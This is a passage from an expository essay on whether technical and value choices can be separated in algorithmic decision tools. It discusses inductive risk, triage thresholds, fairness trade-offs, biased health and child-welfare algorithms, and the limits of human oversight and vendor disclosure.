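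The specialists' argument supports the companies. Anyone can agree on whether a problem is solved, especially if a computer has checked the proof, but nobody has a comparable test for understanding. Plato's and Dewey's arguments support the medallists, who use proofs every day, know what proofs are for, and are among the first to be affected when the supply of proofs changes. A mathematician may value a failed attempt that introduces a new method more than a correct proof that nobody can learn from, but the failed attempt earns no credit on a benchmark that counts solved problems.

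Other people use mathematics too, however. The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, for example, means that engineers can stop looking for a fast method that always beats the standard approximation on certain problems, unless they expect someone to show that P equals NP. Knowing this helps them whether or not anyone finds the proof illuminating. The medallists also have careers and a discipline to protect, much as the two department heads in Milwaukee each had a view of what a playground was for. They have a strong claim to say what counts as progress in mathematics, but a weaker one to say what a proof is worth to an engineer who only needs the result.

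## Can technical choices be separated from value choices?

Christiano's division of labour, in which citizens choose aims and experts choose means, works only if experts can choose means without also choosing aims. For the triage program, engineers would have to estimate each patient's risk without judging how bad it is to leave a deteriorating patient waiting. Philosophers of science have argued since the late 1940s about whether such neutrality is possible.

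### How sure is sure enough?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientific work cannot be separated from value judgements. Other writers had already pointed out that values influence which problems scientists study, but Rudner thought this a weak argument, because an opponent can answer that choosing a problem comes before the science begins. His own argument was about the science itself. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept one, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A chemist should want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than an inspector needs to pass a batch of belt buckles. By the same reasoning, an engineer who declares a triage program safe has made a value judgement, even if the engineer looked only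 at data.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do, instead of accepting or rejecting any hypotheses. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A physician is thinking of giving it to a child, and a vet to a monkey. Suppose tests make it 99.9% probable that the batch is safe, which is enough for the vet but not for the physician. Reporting the 99.9% lets each of them decide correctly, whereas simply accepting or rejecting the batch would mislead one of them.

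### From a probability to a decision

In a footnote, Jeffrey gives the rule that the physician and the vet would each apply. To choose between two actions, a person needs to know only the probability of each possible case and how much better or worse one action is than the other in that case.

Suppose the choice is whether to treat someone who has a probability p of becoming ill. Let M be the cost of a miss, which means not treating a person who becomes ill. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which means treating a person who would have stayed well. Treating saves M with probability p and wastes F with probability 1 − p, so it is better on average when

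pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + M).

The threshold for action is therefore the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. The emergency department's 5% limit came from this formula. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%.

Suppose a program estimates the risk that each of 1,000 people will become ill without treatment. It estimates a 40% risk for 100 of them, 15% for 300 and 3% for 600. If the estimates are right, about 103 people will become ill without treatment.

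| Cost of a miss | Threshold | People treated | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times a false alarm | 10% | 400 | 18 | 315 |
| 2 times a false alarm | 33% | 100 | 63 | 60 |
| Same as a false alarm | 50% | 0 | 103 | 0 |

The program and its estimates are the same in every row, but the number of people treated ranges from 400 to none. Many machine-learning tools output "yes" when the estimate is above 50%, unless someone changes the setting. A team that keeps that setting has treated the two errors as equally bad, perhaps without noticing.

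The example also supports Jeffrey, because people don't have to agree on the exact cost ratio. Any ratio between about 6 and 32 leads to treating the same 400 people, so a doctor who says 9 and a patient who says 25 don't need to settle their disagreement. An engineer can show them this without judging which ratio is right.

### Values inside the estimate

Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists need only report probabilities. A scientist who reports a probability of 3% is still making a claim, and must decide whether the evidence for it is good enough. Suppose the figure comes from 30 earlier patients, one of whom became ill. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from almost zero to 17%, so the true risk for the 600 people in that group could be above the 10% threshold. Somebody has to decide whether to collect more records before the hospital relies on the figure,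 and that means weighing the harm from delay against the harm from a mistake.

Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He thought a scientist could be 3% confident that a patient will become ill without first accepting the statement "the probability is 3%". But he considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest against his position and conceded that the difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that science doesn't look the way he described it, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws and attach no probability to them.

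Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* later defended Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. The distinction also matters for software, because the program has to display a number even if the engineer's private opinion about the 600 people is vague.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found a more serious problem with Jeffrey's proposal. She argues that scientists face "inductive risk", the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, long before they have a probability to report. They choose a method, classify the data and select assumptions for interpreting them, and a mistake at any of these stages can hurt people.

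Her main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats the pollutant dioxin for two years and then looked for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the study. Pathologists classified the same rat liver slides three times, in 1978, 1980 and 1990, with different results. The third time, a contractor working for the paper industry assembled seven pathologists, who could not agree and settled the diagnoses by majority vote. Maine then relaxed its rules on dioxin in water.

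Counting doubtful slides of rat liver as healthy makes dioxin look safer than it may be, and the public bears the risk, while counting them as cancerous may impose needless costs on industry. Hiding from pathologists which rats received dioxin would normally help, because any bias would then affect all the groups equally. But the higher doses had visibly damaged the rats' livers, so the pathologists could recognise those slides, and most of the doubtful cases were among them.

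Anyone who trains a program on medical records faces similar choices. Suppose the records list 45 of the 300 people at 15% risk in the example as having become ill. In 21 of these cases, doctors had moved the patient to intensive care only as a precaution. If the engineer decides those 21 don't count, the group's estimated risk falls to 8%. With a 10% threshold, the hospital will treat none of the 300. The doctors and patients chose the threshold, as Jeffrey wanted, but the engineer's decision about 21 records has more effect on these people.

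A defender of Jeffrey could say the engineer should report both estimates, 15% and 8%. That is good advice for one such choice, but a project with ten choices, each with two reasonable options, has 1,024 possible sets of estimates. No committee can consider them all, so the engineer has to judge which to report.

In a later chapter, *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas considers whether outside overseers could make these judgements for scientists. The overseers would have to follow the work at every stage and have the power to change it, which scientists would probably resent. They would also depend on the scientists to tell them what could go wrong. Before the first atomic test in 1945, several physicists realised that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe calculated that the chance was tiny enough to disregard. Few people outside Los Alamos could have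 thought of the danger, let alone ruled it out.

Douglas argues that values can help determine how much evidence a scientist demands, but can never take the place of evidence. An engineer may count the 21 doubtful cases as illnesses because missing a sick patient would be terrible, but not because doing so would make the program look more useful. She limits her argument to research with practical effects, which includes any program that helps decide who gets treatment.

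She makes a strong case that engineers cannot avoid such judgements, but it doesn't follow that they should rely on their own values in making them. An engineer who knows that the department considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm can use that ratio when classifying doubtful records, just as the hospital uses it to set the threshold.

### When fairness measures conflict

The hospital committee that made three incompatible demands of its triage program had run into a general result. Alexandra Chouldechova published it in 2017, in work on tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. It relates four quantities:

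- The base rate, b, is the share of a group who will reoffend.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who will reoffend.
- The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- The false alarm rate is the share of people who won't reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway.

Chouldechova's identity is

false alarm rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate).

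Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 defendants, whose base rates are 50% and 30%.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| Total flagged, so that 60% are reoffenders | 583 | 350 |
| Flagged by mistake | 233 | 140 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False alarm rate | 47% | 20% |

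Among people who would not have reoffended, members of the first group are more than twice as likely to be flagged as members of the second. Engineering cannot remove this difference while precision and miss rates stay equal across the groups, unless their base rates also become equal or the tool stops making false alarms. At the same precision, lowering the first group's false alarm rate to 20% would require the tool to miss 70% of that group's reoffenders instead of 30%.

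A judge may care most about precision, so that a flag means the same thing for every defendant. A defendant who would never have reoffended has more reason to care about the false alarm rate. The identity doesn't settle which of these measures should take priority. The technical and value choices can be separated fairly well here, since an engineer can work out the trade-offs of each option and leave the choice to someone else.

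But even describing a single disparity involves a choice. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) studies what happens when an agency ranks people by need and serves them in order until its resources run out. Suppose the 1,000 people in the treatment example are 500 from the east of a city and 500 from the west. The east has 80 of the 100 people at highest risk and 170 of the 300 at medium risk. If the hospital treats 400 people, it treats 50% of the easterners and 30% of the westerners. If it can treat only 100, it treats 16% of the easterners and 4% of the westerners.

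The cut reduced the gap in treatment rates between easterners and westerners from 20 percentage points to 12, but it increased the relative gap. Easterners were 1.7 times as likely as westerners to get treatment before the cut and are four times as likely after it. A manager could cite the first measure to report that the cut made treatment more equal. Moon and Guha proved that under strict ranking the relative gap can grow without limit as resources become scarcer. An agency can instead reserve a share of places for each category, which gives lower-ranked people some chance but may leave people with greater needs unserved.

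All these calculations also take the base rates as given, but those rates usually come from records of who was arrested again, not who committed another crime. If the police arrest members of the first group more readily for the same conduct, the true rates of reoffending may be closer together than 50% and 30%.

### Predicting the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, describes an example of this problem. American health systems were using a commercial algorithm to pick patients for programmes that gave extra care to people with the greatest health needs. But the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost looks like a sensible proxy for health needs because sick people generally cost more to treat and insurers already have the bills.

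The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. The researchers then trained new versions of the algorithm on different targets. Black patients made up 14% of the top-scoring patients when the target was total cost, and 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

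If Recht is right that the measure determines the procedure, whoever chose cost as the target made the most important decision before training began. Reporting probabilities, as Jeffrey recommends, would not have helped, because even accurate probabilities would have been about cost rather than need. An insurer that wants to know next year's bills should predict cost, but the harm here came from using that prediction as a measure of need.

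A program can also predict the right illness and still direct help to the wrong people. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that introducing a prediction tool amounts to a change of policy and should be judged by its effects. They report that a system for warning Wisconsin schools about pupils at risk of dropping out seems to have done little or nothing for those pupils.

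One reason is that the people at highest risk may not be the ones treatment would help most. Suppose the hospital can treat only 100 of its 1,000 people. Among those at 40% risk, many of whom are already very frail, treatment prevents one in ten of the illnesses that would otherwise occur. Among those at 15% risk, it prevents two in three. Treating the 100 people at highest risk would therefore prevent four illnesses, while treating 100 people at 15% risk would prevent ten. The threshold formula misses this because it assumes that treatment works equally well for everyone. A designer can fix the problem by predicting the benefit of treatment instead of the risk, but then has to decide what counts as a benefit.

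### The British liver score

Britain's system for allocating donated livers shows how much can depend on that decision. The British Liver Trust explains that there are not enough livers for everyone who needs one, and several people may match the same liver. Since 2018 a national scheme has used a Transplant Benefit Score, calculated from facts about the donor and the patient, to help decide who is offered each liver. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the aim is to give the liver to the patient most likely to benefit. The agency expected the scheme to increase the years of life gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

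The score compares how long a patient is likely to live with and without the transplant, but only over the next five years. In April 2025, a group of patient charities argued in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) that a five-year follow-up underestimates the benefit to younger people. The following invented figures illustrate the objection.

| | Younger patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived in the next five, without a transplant | 4 | 2 |
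| Years lived in the next five, with a transplant | 4.6 | 4 |
| Gain over five years | 0.6 | 2 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 25 | 8.5 |

The older patient gains more over five years, but the younger one gains more over a lifetime. A statistician could defend the five-year limit on technical grounds, since a thirty-year forecast would be largely guesswork. But the limit also ignores any years of life after the fifth. Removing it would not make the score neutral, because counting whole lifetimes gives young patients an advantage that some people would call age discrimination. The scheme's two stated aims can't settle the matter, because the younger patient would gain more years but the older one is more likely to die waiting.

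People have sometimes set aside statistical findings when deciding what counts in the score. In May 2023, after two of its committees discussed the matter, the scheme stopped giving any weight to whether certain patients were in hospital. NHS Blood and Transplant had found this factor statistically significant in its models for patients without cancer. A significance test can show that a factor helps predict survival, but it can't determine whether that factor should affect who gets a liver.

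The agency has since reviewed the whole scheme. PSC Support described a draft of the review in September 2025. The charity supports people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in patients in their twenties or thirties. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the draft recommended that the score should not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also recommended a simpler score based on need and quality of life, an appeals process, and a tool for calculating scores. The charity supported these changes but complained that the agency had not made adjustments to the existing scheme that it had agreed to more than five years earlier.

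In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that the work would move to implementation, but he gave no date for a new score. Statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant were still helping to evaluate and carry out the changes late that year.

Scoring patients by need instead of benefit changes the aim, since the patient in greatest need may gain little from a transplant. Statisticians can calculate either score, but statistical expertise isn't enough to decide which one Britain should use.

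### Criteria that nobody wrote down

Critics of the liver score had a published aim to argue with, but other projects leave much less on record. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) examines 15 months of work on a program that sorts citizens' proposals by theme. The proposals come from the Brazilian government's public participation website, which has received more than 60,000 of them since 2023.

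The researchers used 43 project documents to reconstruct 61 criteria for judging the program. Most were technical metrics or checks that the software worked. Only one recorded a judgement by people who knew the field, such as whether a theme made sense for a proposal. The team had explicitly stated fewer than a third of the criteria, and the researchers inferred the rest.

In interviews, participants described two judgements that had mattered a great deal, though nobody had set a threshold for either. Domain experts read a sample of the results and considered the classification "still very far off". Others weighed whether the program was mature enough to go live without damaging the website's credibility.

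The choice of themes was another value choice that looked technical. The team adopted an existing government vocabulary, mainly because it was available and officials recognised it. The director of the government body that had requested the website called this vocabulary "the language of the administration, not the language of the citizen". For simplicity, the team also limited the program to two themes for each proposal, although some proposals fitted three or four. A proposal for a women's shelter, for example, might concern housing, health and policing. If the program left out one of those themes, the officials responsible for it might never see the proposal.

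The figure of one in 61 probably understates how much domain experts contributed, because few of the documents came from the government side. The first author had also worked on the program, so the researchers were partly studying a colleague's decisions. Still, the interviews and documents together are good evidence that a project's written criteria can omit the judgements that determine whether people accept its results.

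### How far the separation works

Separating technical choices from value choices works best at the end of a project. Once a program produces risk estimates that people have reason to trust, an engineer can draw up the kind of menu De Unánue and Sobrino propose, and someone else can choose from it.

The target is chosen before any modelling, so Rudner's opponents would say that engineers can easily leave it to others. A hospital could ask its doctors and patients whether a program should predict cost, illness or the benefit of treatment, and engineers could start from the answer. But people often revise their aims once they see some results, as the patients' panel did with its 2% limit. In Brazil, a list of themes seemed nearly finished when someone rejected it as not at all what they wanted.

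The choices in between are the hardest to hand over, because there are so many and only the engineers know about most of them. Engineers could still find out which ones matter by changing one choice at a time and rerunning the program. For ten choices, this takes ten extra runs instead of the 1,024 needed to test every combination. Perhaps eight of the changes move nobody across the threshold, while counting precautionary transfers as illness moves 300 people. The department's doctors can then discuss that choice and ignore the eight. This method can miss choices that matter only in combination, but it would have caught the problem with the 21 records.

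Such tests cover only the alternatives somebody has thought of. The builders of the American health algorithm could have tried ten ways of predicting cost without learning that cost understated Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues found this by comparing patients' scores with their illnesses.

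## Can people who did not build a system check it?

Obermeyer and colleagues found bias in a health algorithm they did not build. Outsiders can sometimes spot a fault the builders missed, but their chances depend on what they are checking, what they know, and what the builders let them see.

When a triage nurse decides whether to overrule the program after it sends a patient to the waiting room, the nurse is reviewing a single decision. The nurse needs medical knowledge and information about the patient that the program lacks, such as that he has turned grey since he arrived. Understanding how the program works matters less.

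Auditors look at results over many cases, which takes statistics and reliable records. Suppose again that the program misses 4% of the deteriorating patients from one part of a city and 2% of those from another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an auditor needs records of about 1,140 deteriorating patients from each part. If one patient in ten deteriorates, that means more than 11,000 arrivals from each, so no nurse could notice the problem during a shift. A statistician who has never worked in a hospital could find it, but might not know that patients who gave up and went home are recorded as having waited safely.

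People can also question the standard itself, by asking whether the program should predict cost at all or whether 5% is the right limit. Nurses and patients have most of the knowledge this requires, because they know what the decision is for and how it affects people. They need a specialist mainly to tell them what else the program could do.

### Call screeners and faulty scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare call screeners a program to help them decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The program uses county records to estimate the risk that a child will end up in care or that someone will report the family again, and displays a score from 1 to 20. If the score for care is 18 or more, a screener can decide against investigating only with a supervisor's approval.

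The county later discovered that a software fault had been turning some records into zeros, so screeners had seen wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used data on 11,802 reports to study how the screeners had responded. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but around 30% of the others. Their concern was apparently justified, because when investigators visited the families whose scores were too low, they opened a case for more than half of them, compared with 15% of the others.

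Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of the families whose displayed score called for an investigation, and 57% when that score was wrong.

The program still seems to have influenced the screeners. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the families with the highest correct scores, up from 58%. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners could correct its mistakes because they still heard the calls, could look up the original records, and had learned the job without a score. The screeners corrected individual decisions, but they don't seem to have realised that the software was broken. Finding the fault would have taken an audit.

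Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) later studied how the screeners affected racial disparities. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, they compared the screeners' decisions from 2016 to 2018 with a rule that would have investigated every child the program rated high-risk.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
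|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Screeners using the program | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

Under the rule, the county would have investigated 58% of all the children, a larger share than the screeners investigated in either group. Investigating fewer families may therefore explain some of the smaller gap, but it can't explain all of it. Black children were 1.36 times as likely as white children to have a high score, and 1.56 times as likely to have one high enough to require a supervisor's approval. If the county had simply required a higher score for an investigation, the relative gap would probably have grown, whereas under the screeners it fell to 1.16.

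The same research also shows how faulty records can mislead auditors. In the team's first analysis, the program alone was accurate for 51.0% of children and the screeners for 46.5%. The county then supplied corrected records, which removed many duplicate identities for the same child. With these, the screeners were more accurate, at 50.4% to the program's 48.4%, and an apparent rise of about ten percentage points in investigations after the program's introduction disappeared. The finding about racial gaps held, but Stapleton and colleagues no longer think these data support a clear conclusion about accuracy.

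They also found that screeners disagreed with which outcomes the program predicted and how its accuracy was measured. They argue that scoring screeners on the program's targets means judging them on something they aren't trying to do. More accurate records would not answer this objection, because it is to the standard itself.

Grimon and Mills (2025) avoided that problem in *Better Together?* by using hospital records instead of the child-welfare agency's own decisions. In a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, teams of about five social workers in another American county could consult a similar score for some families but not for others. A fairly simple statistical model produced the score, and the teams were free to ignore it. Children in families whose scores the teams could see had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families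 in both groups.

The teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they no longer had to search through a family's history and had more time to consider what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. They could not test this directly, because letting the tool decide by itself was legally and practically impossible. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the tool helped the teams, but weaker evidence for this estimate.

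### Judges who overrule the algorithm

Bail judges did much worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A points-based formula estimated each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges could overrule the formula for any reason. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), they did so for 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and 54% of those it recommended detaining.

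Judges may overrule the formula because they are stricter or more lenient than its designers, or because they disagree with its ranking of defendants by risk. To isolate disagreements about risk, the researchers compared each judge with the formula at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or get arrested again. If releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have led to only 14 such cases, the judge's choices added two. The judge will have jailed some of those 80, so researchers can't observe how they would have behaved if released, which is the selective labels problem again. But because the court assigns judges more or less at random, researchers can estimate the missing outcomes from similar defendants whom other judges released.

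On average, the misconduct rate under the judges' decisions was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the formula's. When they overruled the formula, about 90% of the judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better to choose their overrides by tossing a coin.

The better judges had about as much experience as the others and similar politics, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. They differed from the others in how they used information that the formula left out. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also overreacted to vivid cases. After hearing about a defendant who was arrested for a violent crime while on release, they jailed more low-risk people in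 unrelated cases. To identify the better judges, a court would have had to count how often each one was right, as Meehl recommended, because it could not have picked them out from their CVs.

The two groups faced different tasks, which may explain much of the contrast. The screeners were correcting a broken program, and the right information was in records they could open. The judges were trying to improve on a formula that worked, usually by reading a report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Judges also never find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so they can't learn from wrongly overriding the formula to jail someone. And the law required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so they could not defend an override by citing another aim, as a social worker often can.

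Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared cases in which bail judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendations. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges expect less blame for a release that goes badly if the algorithm recommended it, which would also give them less reason to look for its mistakes.

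### Does a person with an AI beat the better of the two?

Child protection and bail are only two fields. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary.

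On average, people with AI did 0.64 better on this scale than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems the person made the final decision, so these figures are mostly about people reviewing an AI's advice.

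One set of experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one, for example, also can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject. If that is right, human review becomes less useful as the AI improves.

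An organisation can only choose the better of its staff and its program if it has measured both. A hospital that doesn't know whether its nurses or its program are more accurate might sensibly combine them, since the combination at least tends to beat the nurses alone.

Most of those experiments tested older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models, using 1,955 results from 420 papers available by October 2026. The pattern was much the same, with people using AI beating people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people using AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed studies, so it probably offers little evidence about the newest models, but it isn't obvious that a better AI would make its reviewers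 more useful.

People and AI did better together when they divided the work than when both attempted all of it. This fits Alur and colleagues' idea of asking experts only about cases where they add information. The comparison is exploratory, though, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

AI agents carried out the 2026 analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, and had a model from a different company or family check a larger sample. They acknowledge that models from different families can make the same mistakes.

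### Technologists editing marketing copy

Reviewers of an AI's writing have to know what good writing in that field looks like. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested whether other skills can make up for that knowledge. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) describes the experiment, which involved 78 employees of IG, a British financial technology firm. Some regularly wrote articles for its website, some were marketing specialists who did not, and some were software developers and data scientists. Each planned and then wrote an article, and the researchers randomly chose who could use the company's AI tool. IG executives rated the results from 1 to 5.

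The AI removed the differences between the groups in planning. With its help, the writers averaged 4.12, the marketers 4.18 and the technologists 4.05, all higher than the 3.82 the writers averaged without it. In writing, the marketers scored 3.92 with AI, close to the writers' 3.96, but the technologists scored only 3.38, about the same as their 3.42 without it.

In *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’*, Candelon and Bojinov (2026) use interviews to explain the difference. Bojinov also co-wrote the study. The technologists edited the text as if it were technical documentation. They removed phrases that sounded like marketing, made articles too short for search engines to rank well, and cut the lines that invited readers to act. One data scientist admitted, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" The marketers had never written such articles either, but they knew what the articles were for.

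The claim that technologists made the AI's text worse relies on the interviews, because the scores compare people with and without AI rather than edited and unedited text. Many of the technologists pasted in the AI's suggestions unchanged. The sample was also small, averaging 13 people for each combination of job and tool. But the marketers used the same AI and scored half a point higher, so the technologists' familiarity with software did not make up for what they didn't know about marketing. An engineer who reviews a triage program's advice about individual patients is likely to have the same difficulty.

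The knowledge reviewers need may also become scarcer. *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) reports interviews with system administrators, who keep organisations' computers running. One said AI might complete "60 to 70%" of a task but the final adjustments still took expertise. Administrators traditionally gained that expertise through practice and mentoring, which AI now lets beginners skip. Allegheny's screeners learned to judge calls before they had a score to rely on. Nobody knows whether screeners who start with the score will be as good at noticing when it is wrong.

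### Oversight as an excuse

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. His more serious criticism was that such policies can legitimise flawed systems. An agency that could never defend letting a faulty program decide who gets help may win approval by adding an official who can overrule it. If the official rarely catches the faults, the public gets false reassurance, and the official takes the blame for decisions that the agency's leaders and the vendor shaped.

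The American health algorithm shows how this could happen. A doctor reviewing one patient at a time would see a score that plausibly matched how ill the patient was. The doctor could not see that Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same score, yet the hospital could truthfully say that a doctor had approved every decision.

De-Arteaga and colleagues reply that software faults are always possible, and that in Allegheny County people with the authority to disagree limited the harm from one such fault. Grimon and Mills reply that keeping an imperfect tool away from people also has drawbacks. Some American states have held back such tools over worries about bias, but the workers in the trial were making biased decisions without one. With the score, they investigated fewer low-risk Black children, with no detectable increase in harm, although Black children made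 up only 4% of the sample.

Angelova and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that no single oversight policy is right everywhere because a policy's effect depends on who does the overseeing. If a court kept good enough records to identify its most accurate judges, it could let them overrule the formula freely and restrict the rest.

Green can accept all of this, since he was not arguing for full automation. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm, produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system. The child-protection trial is close to the kind of evidence he has in mind. It refutes the claim that human oversight is useless, but it doesn't show that an official in another agency, with less time and no extra information, will help. The criticism is therefore strongest against a rule that requires a person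 to be present without testing what the person achieves.

Such tests need many cases. A small county might take years to collect as many as Grimon and Mills did, and would probably have to rely on results from elsewhere or on what the vendor tells it.

### What vendors tell their customers

Vendors often tell public agencies very little about their systems. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks AI vendors to complete a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions about how a system works, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 FactSheets submitted by October 2025 and interviewed 19 people who write or use them.

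Vendors reported no performance results in 21 of the 39 cases. Most of these vendors named a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no figure. Twenty-two received the lowest score on a three-point scale for how much they disclosed about training data. Vendors were much better at explaining what their product was for and where it should not be used, and 16 got the top score for that.

Where vendors did give figures, buyers could seldom interpret them. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Suppose it tested a chatbot for residents on 900 easy questions about opening hours and 100 hard ones about who qualifies for housing support. The chatbot could have got every hard question wrong and still scored 90%. None of the vendors reported results on a public dataset, which would at least have let buyers compare products.

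When asked about bias, another vendor said it managed the problem through "a mandatory human review process". This approach worries Green because it makes the agency's own staff the safeguard, though no one has shown that they can do the job.

Vendors had reasons for saying so little. The coalition publishes many of the FactSheets, and vendors fear that competitors will get even private answers through public-records requests. Many also build their products on another company's language model and don't know what data it was trained on. Small firms hoped the FactSheet would bring in customers, so they filled it with the benefits of their products. Some buyers wanted this, including a city finance specialist who did not care how the AI worked, only "how does it solve the problem?"

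Agencies that wanted more detail did not always have staff who could assess it. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore recommend treating a FactSheet as the start of a conversation and using independent audits, trial runs and other governments' experience to judge quality. One privacy specialist described a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the agency not to use them against it. Such trust helps, but an agency still has to check whether the answers are true.

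A city can partly check a housing chatbot without seeing the vendor's code. Its housing officers could collect 200 real questions from residents, write down the correct answers and count how many the chatbot gets right. If it gets 180 right, its true accuracy on such questions is probably between about 85% and 94%. A statistician can calculate that range, but the housing officers have to choose the questions, because they know which wrong answers would cause a family to lose its home.

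## How laws and AI companies divide the work

A city that tests its own housing chatbot chooses the questions, marks the answers and sets the passing score. Laws and AI companies usually divide these jobs between groups. One group writes a standard in general terms, and another turns it into tests. Whoever can rewrite the standard has the most power over it. The people who check a system against the tests may belong to either group or to neither.

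### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including programs that triage emergency patients. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to reduce the system's risks until the remaining ones are "acceptable". Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use, and how effective they are depends heavily on who they are and what they can see. A hospital could not use any of these articles to determine whether a 5% limit on waiting patients' risk is low enough.

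The details of the EU AI Act's requirements are supposed to come from harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Their joint committee of experts, JTC 21, drafts the standards for AI. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a provider who follows it has met the duties it covers. Providers can prove compliance another way, but most will probably follow the standard because it is easier. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider also checks its own compliance, though national authorities can investigate later.

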